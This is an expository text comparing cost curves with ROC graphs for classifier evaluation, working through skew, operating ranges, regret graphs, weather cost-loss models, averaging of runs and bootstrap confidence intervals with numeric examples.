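Drummond and Holte call the envelope the exact counterpart of the hull, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues disagree. A point on the hull is a pair of achievable error rates, with no rule for when to use it, whereas the envelope assumes that the user picks the best threshold at every skew. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that the area under the envelope need not improve when the area under the hull does. For example, the area under the hull of B and the two trivial classifiers is 0.80, and the average height of their envelope over all skews is 0.160. Replacing B with a classifier at (0, 0.59) would make the area under the hull slightly worse, at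 0.795, but the average height better, at 0.145.

Geometrically, corners still correspond exactly to segments. The objection is to treating the envelope as the cost a user will actually incur, since a user who sets the threshold by some other rule will incur at least that cost and often more. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose another curve for users who flag a share of cases equal to the skew, and each point on it corresponds to a point on the ROC curve.

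### Comparison with the trivial classifiers

The two trivial classifiers are the diagonals of the cost graph. They form a triangle with the horizontal axis, with its peak at skew 0.5 and cost 0.5. Wherever a classifier's line is above this triangle, giving every case the same label would cost less, so Drummond and Holte usually draw only the lower half of the graph.

A classifier's operating range is the set of skews at which its line is below both diagonals. The line crosses the always-negative diagonal where z = FP + (FN − FP)·z, which gives z = FP/(FP + TP), and the always-positive diagonal at z = TN/(TN + FN). The operating range is 0.09 to 0.66 for A, 0.20 to 0.80 for B, and 0.34 to 0.91 for C. This explains why B did worse than a trivial rule in both fraud conditions, whose skews of 0.167 and 0.833 are just outside its range. At least one of the classifiers is below both diagonals at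 every skew between 1/11 and 10/11.

In ROC space, the slopes of the lines from the classifier's point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same limits, but people judge slopes badly by eye. The smallest FP and the largest TP on the hull, excluding the trivial corners, give a rough estimate. In an example from Drummond and Holte, the estimated range is 0.05 to 0.94, while the true range is 0.14 to 0.85.

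Researchers can miss this problem even in published comparisons. Domingos (1999) tested ways of making decision trees sensitive to costs, with one error costing 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as much as the other. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of this work on sonar data. The best trees were useful only for probability-cost values from 0.28 to 0.75 when they repeated training cases of one class, and from 0.25 to 0.82 when they removed cases instead. The cost ratios of 5 and 10 fall outside both ranges, so the comparison at those ratios was between classifiers that should not have been used there.

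Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, describe a similar finding about software. Jiang, Cukic and Menzies (2008) used cost curves to compare methods for predicting which modules of a program contain faults, and concluded that many of the methods hardly beat a trivial classifier, especially at very high and very low risk.

A graph can also be drawn mainly to compare classifiers with a trivial one. The Canadian border agency applied an expensive chemical test to every container it selected for inspection, which is equivalent to using a trivial classifier. Hoshino and colleagues (2009) plotted the share of this policy's cost that a classifier would save, which is 1 − (normalised cost)/z. In the running example, A saves 25% over the always-negative rule at z = 1/6, because A costs 0.125 and the rule costs 0.167.

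### How large a difference is

To compare two classifiers on a cost graph, one measures the vertical gap between their lines at a chosen skew. At a skew of 5/6, the gap between A and C is 0.425 − 0.125 = 0.300.

The same number can be computed in ROC space, but it takes more work. The difference in cost is the vertical distance between the two points weighted by z, minus the horizontal distance weighted by 1 − z. For A and C this is 0.45 × 5/6 − 0.45 × 1/6 = 0.300. The straight-line distance between the points isn't the right measure. With whole ROC curves, one must first find the point the user would choose on each curve at that skew.

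Peter Flach's construction finds the cost of a single classifier by drawing the iso-performance line through its ROC point and reading off FP where the line meets the descending diagonal, TP = 1 − FP. Cost is constant along an iso-performance line, and on the diagonal FN equals FP, so the normalised cost there is FP. For A at a slope of 5, the line TP = 0.25 + 5·FP meets the diagonal at FP = 0.125, which is A's cost. Each operating condition requires a new line.

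An example from Drummond and Holte shows how hard it is to judge the size of a classifier's advantage over guessing from an ROC graph. The ROC curve of a naive Bayes classifier on the sonar data looks good because it is well above the diagonal that represents guessing. But its cost curve shows an error rate of about 0.3 at 0.5 on the horizontal axis, which Drummond and Holte consider adequate but not especially good.

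The second example compares four criteria that C4.5 can use to choose the test at each node of a decision tree. Their ROC curves on the sonar data are close together and tangled, but the DKM criterion is visibly better than the others. The cost curves separate cleanly and show that DKM is best everywhere. For probability-cost values from about 0.3 to 0.6, though, it is barely better than the entropy criterion, so a user in that range has little reason to switch from entropy.

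The fraud manager's shortlist of B and C covers skews from 0.5 to 0.8. If the manager can have only one of them, C is the safer choice, because it costs at most the equivalent of 0.125 false alarms per case more than B, while B costs up to 0.25 more than C. The vertical gaps between the cost curves seem to favour B, since C is at most 0.075 above B, at a skew of 0.5, and B is at most 0.06 above C, at 0.8. But these two gaps are fractions of different totals. Vertical gaps are reliable for comparing classifiers at one skew, but gaps at different skews need to be converted before they are compared.

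### Where one classifier takes over from another

In cost space, the preference between two classifiers changes where their cost curves cross. The x-coordinate of the crossing is the skew at which this happens, and the change occurs at every combination of costs and priors with that skew.

Holte and Drummond give an example from landslide prediction, where class frequencies and error costs vary between localities and are hard to estimate. Frattini and colleagues (2010) found that one model was best at all skews below 0.8 and another was best above 0.8. To choose a model, a planner only has to decide whether a locality's skew is above or below 0.8.

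The preference between two classifiers changes at the skew given by the slope of the line that touches both ROC curves from above. The point where the curves cross has little to do with it. Suppose one team has only A and another has only B, and each team can also use the trivial classifiers. A's ROC curve goes from (0, 0) to A to (1, 1), and B's goes from (0, 0) to B to (1, 1). The curves cross at FP = 0.136 and TP = 0.545, but the line that touches both from above passes through A and B. Its slope is 2, so the preference changes at a skew of 1/3.

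To reach the crossing point, the first team would have to use A on ten cases out of eleven and flag the eleventh regardless of its features. The second team would have to use B on about two thirds of cases and leave the rest unflagged. Neither would do this to minimise cost, because a mixture never costs less than the lower-cost of its two parts. The crossing point has the cost line 0.136 + 0.318z, so at a skew of 1/3 it costs 0.242, whereas A and B both cost 0.200. More generally, Drummond and Holte note that both curves have the same performance where they cross, but that this performance is suboptimal for any costs or class frequencies.

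The crossing does matter when false alarms are limited. With FP capped at 0.10, the first team can catch 53% of positives and the second 40%. With a cap of 0.15, the first can catch 55% and the second 60%. The better team changes at a cap of 0.136, where the curves cross.

### A one-level tree against a full tree

Drummond and Holte introduce cost lines with two classifiers trained on the Japanese credit data, in which a positive case is an approved application. One is a decision tree built by C4.5. The other is a single-level tree built by Holte's program 1R, so it decides every application on one feature. Their cost lines cross at a skew of 0.445, with C4.5 having the lower cost below that point and 1R above it. The two ends of the graph show that C4.5 wrongly approves fewer applicants and 1R wrongly refuses fewer.

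The crossing is at a skew of 44.5%, the proportion of positives in the dataset. If both errors cost the same, the skew equals this proportion, so the two classifiers have the same accuracy on this dataset. They perform equally only at this skew, and a bank is unlikely to operate at it.

Suppose a wrong approval costs five times as much as a wrong refusal, the ratio in the German credit data. With 44.5% positives, the skew is 0.445/(0.445 + 5 × 0.555) = 0.14, and C4.5 is the better of the two. Refusing everyone has a normalized expected cost of only 0.14 at this skew, so the bank should check that C4.5's line is below the diagonal there before using it.

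Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, uses the same graph in a reply to the statistician David Hand. Hand had argued that complex classifiers often gain little over simple ones, and that unpredictable changes in the conditions of use outweigh these gains. Holte agrees with the first claim and adds evidence. On credit data with the same class mix, always choosing the larger class is 55.5% accurate, one-level trees average 85.5%, and two-level trees average 84.2%. He replies to the second claim that classifiers can still be compared exactly when the class ratio or cost ratio is unknown, by plotting them at every possible value. He accepts that this doesn't help when the cases within a class change.

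### What ROC graphs show better

ROC graphs are still better for several purposes, mostly those where the user must respect a limit rather than minimise a cost. For example, a limit on the false positive rate is a vertical line in ROC space, and the best classifier is where this line meets the hull.

Drummond and Holte call the procedure equally easy in cost space. With a false positive limit of 0.125, one marks that height on the left edge, between the ends of A's line at 0.05 and B's at 0.20. A straight line from the mark through the point where A and B cross reaches the right edge at 0.35, the false negative rate of the best mixture. This matches the 65% of positives found by mixing A and B in ROC space. The construction is simple, but "equally easy" seems generous, since in ROC space one only has to look up from 0.125 on the axis.

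A fixed workload is much harder to show on a cost graph. The earlier limit of 145 reviews, with 100 positives and 500 negatives, is the ROC line TP = 1.45 − 5·FP. Its slope is −5, so the conversion formula gives a skew of 1/(1 − 5) = −0.25, and the cost at that point is 0.1125. A straight line from this point through the crossing of A and B gives the same mixture as before, but drawing it requires extending the graph to the left of zero. With 100 positives and 110 negatives, the point would be at −10, and with equal numbers it would not exist. Drummond and Holte agree that ROC graphs are much better for showing a fixed workload.

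A minimum precision is easier to show in cost space than a workload. Its ROC line passes through (0, 0), and any such line with a positive slope becomes a point on the always-negative diagonal. For a precision of 28.5% with five negatives per positive, the point is at skew 0.334 and cost 0.334. A classifier meets the limit if its line passes through or below this point. At that skew, B meets the limit with a cost of 0.200, while C narrowly fails with a cost of 0.350.

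Precision and workload limits can be drawn together in ROC space, where they bound a region with straight sides. Ratigan and colleagues used this to reanalyse three scores that hospitals use to predict which patients will deteriorate, with data on 362,926 patient stays in seven Connecticut hospitals. The original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two scores. But the ROC curves cross, and when Ratigan and colleagues averaged over a range of cost ratios within the permitted region, each score was best under some limits. NEWS was best once staff could respond to alarms on more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, a later version called NEWS2 was best under a strict precision limit, and the Rothman Index found more of the deteriorating patients under a looser one.

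ROC graphs are also easier to read when a model has many thresholds. A model with 200 distinct scores gives about 200 points in ROC space, all easy to see, but about 200 lines across the whole width of a cost graph. The envelope remains clear, but a single line is hard to follow unless it is highlighted.

ROC graphs suit ranking tasks where no cutoff has been chosen yet, such as deciding which customers to call first. Drummond and Holte say that cost curves apply only to classification. The curve that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose partly removes this limitation, because its average cost over all skews falls linearly as the area under the ROC curve rises.

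Some tasks call for both ROC and cost curves. Holte and Drummond cite work by Chen and colleagues (2009) on detecting hidden signals, where the detector needed an extremely low false positive rate and had to find at least half of the signals. Both requirements are easy to check in ROC space. A false alarm also cost at least 100 times as much as a miss, and Holte and Drummond recommend a cost curve to account for this. Even with equal numbers of signals and non-signals, the skew would be at most 0.01, so one would have to magnify the left edge of the cost curve graph to see the relevant range.

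## Skew, cost proportion and the scale on which loss is measured

The skew z combines class priors and error costs in one number. A user who knows the priors may prefer to fix them and vary only the costs. *Brier Curves* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) defines a version of the loss for each situation. The two versions rank classifiers in the same order at any one operating condition, but their values differ, and averaging them over many conditions can produce different rankings.

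### Loss by cost proportion and loss by skew

The first version holds the priors at known values and has the cost proportion c on the horizontal axis. Write b for the sum of the two error costs, so that C(miss) = b·c and C(false alarm) = b·(1 − c). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set b to 2, and the expected cost becomes

loss by cost proportion = 2{c·p(+)·FN + (1 − c)·p(−)·FP}.

The factor of 2 only sets the unit. When both types of error cost the same, c is 0.5, each error costs 1, and the loss is the error rate.

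The second version is the normalised expected cost from the cost graph:

loss by skew = z·FN + (1 − z)·FP.

To connect them, let D stand for the denominator in the definition of z, which is c·p(+) + (1 − c)·p(−). By that definition, c·p(+) = z·D and (1 − c)·p(−) = (1 − z)·D. Putting these into the first formula gives

loss by cost proportion = 2{z·D·FN + (1 − z)·D·FP} = 2D × loss by skew.

The factor between the two is therefore 2{c·p(+) + (1 − c)·p(−)}, which is the cost of misclassifying every case when the two error costs add up to 2. It depends on the operating condition but is the same for every classifier, so the same classifier is best under both versions at any given condition.

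Suppose 10% of cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so p(+) = 0.1 and c = 0.9. Then c·p(+) and (1 − c)·p(−) are both 0.09, and the skew z is 0.5. Classifier B misses 20% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives, so its loss by skew is 0.20. Multiplying this by 2 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.36 gives its loss by cost proportion, 0.072.

With these priors the factor falls from 1.8 at c = 0 to 0.2 at c = 1. A fixed classifier is still a straight line when plotted against c, but the line runs from 2·p(−)·FP to 2·p(+)·FN. B's line, flat on the skew graph, now slopes down from 0.36 to 0.04. The lines of the two trivial classifiers cross at c = p(−) = 0.9 instead of in the middle. With balanced classes the factor is 1 at every c and z equals c, so the two graphs are identical, as Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri note in *Technical Note* (2011). They also give the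 conversion from skew back to cost proportion:

c = z·p(−) / (z·p(−) + (1 − z)·p(+)).

The cost-proportion version suits a user who knows the priors. Millard and colleagues give the example of a model trained on UK health records and used in the same population. Disease frequency stays roughly the same there, but the cost of a missed case depends on the available treatment and the patient's preferences. A doctor can then find the relevant point on the graph directly from their estimate of the costs.

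The user has to redraw that graph if the prior changes. At p(+) = 0.3, for example, B's line runs from 0.28 to 0.12. On the skew graph the lines stay where they are and the user moves along the axis, from z = 0.5 to z = 0.79 if c is still 0.9. The skew graph is better for problems like phone fraud, where the level of fraud changed from month to month, and for benchmark datasets whose class mix may be an accident of how the data were collected.

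### What a vertical gap is worth

To convert a loss by skew back into money, one multiplies it by p(+)·C(miss) + p(−)·C(false alarm). This multiplier changes along the axis in a way that depends on which cost changes when the cost ratio does, and the graph doesn't show this.

The table gives the value per case of a 0.10 gap between two classifiers on the skew graph, again with 10% positives, under three assumptions about the costs.

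| What stays fixed | Gap at z = 1/6 | Gap at z = 1/2 | Gap at z = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs 1 | 0.108 | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| A miss costs 1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| The two costs add up to 2 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.023 |

The gap on the right is worth five times as much as the gap on the left if the cost of a false alarm is fixed, but a fifth as much if the cost of a miss is fixed. Anyone who concludes from a cost graph that one classifier's large advantage on the left outweighs another's smaller advantage on the right has made an assumption of this kind, probably without noticing.

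The cost-proportion version makes the third assumption explicitly, and Millard and colleagues doubt that it often holds. They consider a model that predicts heart disease and is used for two decisions: whether to offer lifestyle advice, and whether to offer lifestyle advice together with statins. A missed patient loses the benefit of treatment but avoids its price and side effects, so the cost of a miss is the benefit minus those harms. The cost of a false alarm is the harms alone. The two costs therefore add up to the benefit of the treatment to someone who needs it, and holding this sum fixed across the two decisions would mean that adding statins does no good. Net benefit, the scale doctors usually use for such comparisons, instead fixes the cost of a miss, which is also right only in particular cases.

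### Averages over c and over z

The choice between cost proportion c and skew z also affects the average loss over many conditions. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, loss is a straight line on either scale, so if all values are equally likely, the average loss is the line's height at its midpoint. Averaging over c gives p(+)·FN + p(−)·FP, which is the error rate. Averaging over z gives (FN + FP)/2, which ignores the class frequencies. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, describe these averages as weighted and unweighted accuracy.

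With 10% positives, A and B come out in opposite orders:

| | FP | FN | Average over c | Average over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

A has less than half the loss of B on the first average, but B is clearly better on the second. On both graphs, their losses cross at the same operating condition, where a miss costs 4.5 times as much as a false alarm. A has the lower loss on most of the cost-proportion axis, where the crossing is at c = 0.82, but on only a third of the skew axis, where it is at z = 1/3.

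The change of vertical scale pushes in the same direction. Substituting one variable for the other in the integral shows that the average over c is a weighted average of the loss by skew, with weight

2{p(+)·p(−)}² / {z·p(−) + (1 − z)·p(+)}³.

With 10% positives, about 94% of this weight falls on skews below 1/3, where A is better.

Neither average is neutral about costs. Treating all values of c as equally likely gives half the weight to situations in which a miss costs less than a false alarm, which seems odd for most diseases. Treating all values of z as equally likely gives half the weight to situations in which a miss costs more than nine false alarms. A user who can narrow the range of costs doesn't need either average. One who thinks a miss costs between two and four false alarms should choose A, and one who thinks it costs between five and twenty should choose B.

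### Cost plots for weather forecasts

Decades earlier, meteorologists were drawing very similar graphs. In their simplest problem, someone can pay C to protect against bad weather, and loses L if it comes and they are unprotected. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this cost-loss model back to Ångström in 1922. Thompson and Brier (1955) showed that the cheapest long-run policy is to protect whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L.

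Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, plotted expense per unit of loss against C/L for several ways of using official forecasts, such as 24-hour rain forecasts for Boston. Simple "rain" or "no rain" forecasts give straight lines, because their error frequencies are the same for every user. Following Thompson and Brier's rule gives a curve, because users with different C/L then act at different probabilities. For Boston, that curve was the lowest of the realistic options at most values of C/L.

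These lines are cost lines against a reversed axis. Protection costs C whether or not the weather turns bad, so the extra cost of a false alarm is C, while the extra cost of a miss is L − C. The two add up to L, and the cost proportion is c = 1 − C/L. Subtracting the expense of a perfect forecast from Carter's figure leaves

c·p(+)·FN + (1 − c)·p(−)·FP,

which is half the loss by cost proportion. If storms come on 10% of days and protection costs a tenth of the loss, a forecaster with B's error rates leaves the user with an expense of 0.046 per day, as a fraction of L. Perfect forecasts would leave 0.010. The difference of 0.036 is half of the 0.072 calculated above.

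Richardson uses another scale, on which the value of a forecast is its saving over the better of the two trivial policies, divided by the saving a perfect forecast would bring. In the symbols used here, this is 1 − (loss by skew)/min(z, 1 − z). Richardson applied it to five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001–02, taken from the control run of the European weather centre's ensemble system, which gives a yes or no forecast. Users with C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, and those with C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. A classifier that does worse than a trivial rule has a negative value on this scale, which makes it hard to overlook. However, the denominator shrinks towards both ends of the axis, so a small absolute saving there looks large.

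### Regret graphs

Hilden and Glasziou (1996), in *Regret graphs, diagnostic uncertainty and Youden's index*, developed a similar graph for medical tests. Regret is the difference in outcome between the action taken and the action that would have been best in hindsight. The horizontal axis is the patient's pre-test probability of disease. The vertical axis is expected regret in real units, which requires exact values for both costs. The lines for treating everyone and treating no one form a tent, and a test is worth doing where its line passes under the tent.

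If a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1, the regret from treating no one is 9p at disease probability p, and the regret from treating everyone is 1 − p. The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.1, where it is 0.9. Testing with B and following the result gives a regret of 0.2 + 1.6p. If the test itself costs nothing, this is lower than either alternative for patients whose probability of disease is between 2.7% and 31%. At p = 0.1, B reduces regret by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36.

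Hilden and Glasziou prove that this largest proportional cut always equals Youden's index, the sum of a test's sensitivity and specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is TP and specificity is 1 − FP, so for B the index is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. Richardson derives the same result for weather forecasts, where the index is called the Peirce skill score. Both results apply to the best case, a user at z = 0.5, and the proportional cut is smaller for all other users.

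As Drummond and Holte point out, a regret graph is a cost graph with particular costs filled in and without the division by the worst cost. It shows a doctor how large the expected loss is, which a cost graph can't do. But costs vary from patient to patient, so each patient needs a separate regret graph. A cost graph can be used to compare some classifiers before the costs are known. If one classifier's cost curve is below another's everywhere, the first is the better choice for every patient.

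### Turney's standard cost

Turney's *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) compares programs that learn decision trees for medical diagnosis, where the total bill includes the price of the tests as well as the cost of errors. Turney first compared average bills in dollars and ran into trouble. As the penalty for errors rose, the differences between programs became relatively small. Test prices were also on different scales in the five datasets, and any average over penalties gave most weight to the largest ones. Turney therefore divided each bill by a standard cost:

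standard cost = (price of all the tests) + (error rate of always guessing the commonest class) × (cost of the most expensive error).

Replacing the middle term by 1 gives the worst possible cost. Turney preferred the smaller figure as a more realistic upper bound, and no average cost in his experiments exceeded it. It isn't a true upper bound, though. *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) adopts the measure and reports that the cost stayed below it in most experiments but not all.

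Drummond and Holte object that the standard cost doesn't reduce to the error rate when errors cost the same, and that using it requires knowing which class is more common and exactly how much the worst error costs. The running example supports their objection. With 10% positives, free tests and both errors costing 1, the standard cost is 0.1. B has an error rate of 20%, so its cost is 0.2, which is 200% of the supposed bound.

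Turney also varied the ratio of the two error costs from 1:8 to 8:1, keeping the cheaper error at $50. The two costs therefore added up to $100 in the middle of the graph and $450 at either end. The programs' costs came closer together towards the right-hand end, but this happens anyway when error costs rise, so the graph was hard to interpret. Turney wrote that in retrospect the sum of the two error costs should have stayed constant. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues keep it constant in their formula by setting b, the sum of the two costs, to 2.

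### The dispute over loss difference plots

In *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, Adams and Hand (1999) start from what experts can estimate. A banker may be able to say that accepting a bad customer is five to ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, but will struggle to put an amount on either. Adams and Hand consider plotting each classifier's loss, or the difference between two losses, against c, but reject the idea because the ratio alone leaves the overall size of the costs open. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to say that the loss with costs of 5 and 1 is greater than the loss with costs of 4 and 3.

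They kept only the sign of the difference, which shows which of two classifiers has the lower loss at each value of c. They proposed summarising it with the LC (loss comparison) index. The expert gives the lowest, highest and most likely cost ratio, which define a triangular probability distribution over c. The index is the probability that the first classifier has the lower loss minus the probability that the second does, so it runs from −1 to +1.

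The fraud manager from the first section, with five negatives per positive, thinks that a miss costs between five and twenty false alarms. If eight is the most likely figure, the triangle runs from c = 0.833 to c = 0.952 and peaks at 0.889. B and C have equal costs at c = 0.909. About 75% of the triangle's area is on B's side, so the index is 0.50 in favour of B. However, the most that C can save in this range is twice the most that B can, and the index cannot reflect this.

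In one of Adams and Hand's examples, a neural network and a quadratic discriminant classifier for detecting diabetes had almost equal areas under their ROC curves, at 0.779 and 0.778. When a missed diabetic was treated as four to ten times as serious as a false alarm, the index was −1, because the quadratic method had the lower loss throughout that range. The index shows a difference that the areas miss, but it accounts only for uncertainty about the costs. The test set had 230 people, and a different sample might have moved the points where the curves cross. Adams and Hand say that work on measuring this kind of uncertainty was still in progress.

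Drummond and Holte agree that absolute loss cannot be known from the cost ratio alone, but they argue that loss can still be measured as a fraction of the worst possible loss. Costs of 2 and 1 have the same ratio as costs of 20 and 10. The larger costs make every loss ten times as large, including the worst possible loss, so the fraction is the same for both pairs. A user who knows only the ratio can therefore learn, for example, that one classifier incurs 20% of the worst possible loss and another 43%.

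This answers Adams and Hand for any single ratio, but the reply is weaker for their own examples, which compare different ratios. Costs of 5 and 1 and costs of 4 and 3 each give a fraction of the worst case, but the two worst cases are different amounts. Drummond and Holte also call the area under a cost curve the classifier's expected cost when all skews are equally likely. The area is the expected *normalised* cost, which is proportional to the expected cost in money only if the worst possible cost is unrelated to the skew. The average over c needs a similar condition, that the sum of the two error costs is unrelated to their ratio. According to *Technical Note*, Hand later assumed this explicitly. This condition fails in the statins example.

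### Reversed axes and swapped labels

Millard and colleagues reverse the horizontal axis, as do others, and some papers call the positive class "0". The table shows where a miss that costs nine times as much as a false alarm falls on that axis in several of the works discussed here.

| Work | Horizontal axis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | c, with positives labelled 0 | 0.9 |
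| Adams and Hand, medical examples | c, with patients who have the disease labelled 1 | 0.9 |
| Millard and colleagues | Share of the false alarm in the total cost, 1 − c | 0.1 |
| Carter; Richardson | C/L, which equals 1 − c | 0.1 |

Replacing c with 1 − c, or z with 1 − z, converts a reversed axis. This mirrors the graph left to right and leaves the heights unchanged. For example, B's loss of 0.072 is at 0.9 on a graph by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues and at 0.1 on one by Millard and colleagues. If the labels are swapped as well, FN and FP change places, and so do p(+) and p(−).

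Switching which class counts as positive changes both the skew and the error rates, and converting only one of them gives wrong answers that look plausible. *Technical Note* works through 15 cases, 11 of them in class 0. At one threshold the classifier gets all of class 0 right and three of the four class 1 cases wrong. Class 0 is the positive class, so FN is 0, FP is 0.75, and the loss at a skew of 0.8 is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. A reader who assumed that class 1 was positive, as in most software, but left the skew at 0.8 would calculate 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

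Papers can also differ in the direction of their scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use scores where a higher value means a case is more likely to be negative, so they flag cases at or below the threshold. With calibrated scores, that threshold equals the cost proportion c. If a score instead estimates the probability of the positive class, the equivalent rule is to flag cases at or above 1 − c, which is 10% when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

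When a paper doesn't state which way its axis runs, the line for the always-negative rule shows the direction. This rule's only errors are misses, so its loss is zero at the end where misses carry no weight, which is the left end in this text.

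## Averages, confidence intervals and tests on cost curves

The lines drawn so far treat FP and TP as exact, but researchers estimate both from a limited number of cases. A second test set would give slightly different rates and so a slightly different line. This variation matters when combining several runs of an experiment or judging whether a gap between two lines would also appear on new data.

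### Averaging several runs

Researchers often train and test the same method several times, for example by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each in turn. Each run gives its own ROC curve, and there is no agreed way to average them. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi used vertical averaging, which takes the mean TP at each FP. Horizontal averaging takes the mean FP at each TP. Drummond and Holte use two classifiers, at (0.04, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.80), to show that neither method gives the average cost of the runs.

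Each point, joined to (0, 0) and (1, 1), makes a simple ROC curve. The line through the two points has slope 0.40/0.26 = 1.54, which corresponds to a skew of 0.394. At that skew both classifiers have a normalised expected cost of 0.261, so their average cost is 0.261 too. The averaged ROC curves do worse:

| Method of averaging | Cheapest point on the average at skew 0.394 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, in ROC space | (0.30, 0.68) | 0.307 |
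| Horizontal, in ROC space | (0.095, 0.40) | 0.294 |
| Cost curves, at each skew | (0.17, 0.60) | 0.261 |

The problem with the ROC methods is which points they pair. At an FP of 0.30, vertical averaging pairs the second classifier with a point on the first curve where TP is 0.56. To reach that point, a user would have to apply the first classifier to 73% of cases and flag the other 27% without classifying them. At a skew of 0.394, this has a cost of 0.354, and nobody trying to minimise cost would choose it. Horizontal averaging pairs the first classifier with an equally poor mix on the second curve. Averaging the cost curves at each skew pairs the choices that two users would make under the same operating condition.

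Averaging cost curves also handles the operating ranges correctly. At a skew of 0.2, the first classifier has an expected cost of 0.152 and the second 0.280. A user who had only the second would flag nothing, at a cost of 0.200, so the average of the two cost curves is 0.176. Averaging the two classifiers' own lines would give 0.216, which is worse than flagging nothing.

Vertical averaging does suit a user with a fixed limit on false alarms, since it gives the average TP at that limit.

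### A confidence interval for one classifier

The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the one available test set to estimate how much a result would vary between test sets. In *Bootstrap Methods for the Cost-Sensitive Evaluation of Classifiers*, Margineantu and Dietterich (2000) applied it to costs fixed in advance, and Drummond and Holte extended it to the whole range of skews.

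Their example has 30 cases. The classifier flags 16 of the 20 positives and correctly passes 6 of the 10 negatives, so FN is 0.20, FP is 0.40 and the cost line is 0.40 − 0.20z. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 outcomes for the positives, each with a 0.8 chance of being a hit, and 10 outcomes for the negatives, each with a 0.4 chance of being a false alarm.
2. Calculate FN and FP from these outcomes and draw the cost line.
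3. Repeat at least 500 times.
4. At each skew, sort the heights of the lines and cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The remaining range is the 90% confidence interval at that skew.

Every sample has 20 positives and 10 negatives. Drummond and Holte hold these numbers fixed because the user supplies the class mix later by choosing a skew.

The width of the interval follows from a short calculation. FN is a proportion of m positives, so its variance is FN·(1 − FN)/m, and the variance of FP is FP·(1 − FP)/n for n negatives. The two estimates come from separate cases and are independent. The variance of z·FN + (1 − z)·FP is therefore

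σ²(z) = z²·FN·(1 − FN)/m + (1 − z)²·FP·(1 − FP)/n.

In the example the variance of FN is 0.16/20 = 0.008 and that of FP is 0.24/10 = 0.024. At a skew of 0 only the false alarms count, and the standard deviation is √0.024 = 0.155. At a skew of 1 only the misses count, and it is √0.008 = 0.089. Setting the derivative of σ²(z) to zero gives the skew where the interval is narrowest:

z = var(FP) / (var(FP) + var(FN)) = 0.024/0.032 = 0.75.

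The standard deviation there is 0.077, lower than at either end, because the estimate draws on both classes and their errors partly cancel. If FN and FP were equal, the minimum would be at m/(m + n), the proportion of positives in the test set, which is 0.67 here. The minimum is at 0.75 instead because the estimate of FN is more precise than the positives' share of the test set would suggest.

The cost of a trivial classifier is known exactly at every skew, so one can compare the interval with the two diagonals. On the estimated rates, the 30-case classifier beats both trivial classifiers at skews from 0.33 to 0.75. With a normal approximation, its whole 90% interval lies below their costs only from about 0.46 to 0.58. Jiang, Cukic and Menzies used the significance test in this way for software faults. According to Holte and Drummond, they looked for the conditions under which their best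 models were reliably better than a trivial rule.

The formula also shows which class needs more test cases. Classifier B, tested on 100 positives and 500 negatives, has a standard deviation of 0.016 at a skew of 1/6 and 0.033 at 5/6. The skew of 5/6 is the fraud condition in which a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. Almost all the uncertainty there comes from the 100 positives, so collecting ten times as many legitimate accounts would leave the standard deviation at 0.033, while collecting four times as many fraudulent ones would halve it.

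Confidence intervals on the ROC curve don't provide this information directly, because they are intervals for TP and FP rather than cost. In the 30-case example, taking the worst end of a 90% interval for each rate gives a cost 0.174 above the estimate at a skew of 0.75. The interval computed directly on cost extends only 0.127 above the estimate, since both rates are rarely that bad in the same sample.

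These intervals are pointwise, meaning that each has a 90% chance of containing the true value at one skew chosen beforehand. The chance that they contain the whole true line is lower. A single fixed classifier's line is determined by its two endpoints, so widening the intervals by about 30% is enough to give 90% coverage of the whole line, as long as the normal approximation holds.

### Testing the difference between two classifiers

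It is tempting to draw an interval around each of two cost lines and conclude that there is no real difference where they overlap. Drummond and Holte show why this is wrong. If the two estimated costs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Requiring that the intervals not overlap is equivalent to using σ₁ + σ₂, the value of this formula at ρ = −1. This assumes that one classifier does badly on exactly the samples where the other does well. Both classifiers usually do badly on the same cases, so ρ is positive and the difference is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest.

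For example, at a skew of 5/6 and on the same 600 test cases, B has a cost of 0.200 with a 90% interval from 0.145 to 0.255, and C has a cost of 0.125 with an interval from 0.095 to 0.155. The intervals overlap slightly because the gap between the two costs is 0.075, and it would have to be 0.086 to separate them. But a gap of 0.063 would have been enough for significance if B and C had been tested on separate test sets of this size. If B and C are two thresholds on the same score, so that C flags everything B flags, a gap of 0.049 is enough.

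Drummond and Holte resample the two classifiers' decisions together, which accounts for the correlation without having to estimate it. They sort the positives into four groups according to whether both classifiers, only the first, only the second, or neither flags them. They do the same for the negatives, then draw new samples from these groups, keeping the number of cases in each class fixed. For each sample, they subtract one classifier's cost line from the other's to get a difference line. After many samples, the 5% and 95% limits of the difference lines at each skew form the interval, and the difference is significant wherever the interval excludes zero.

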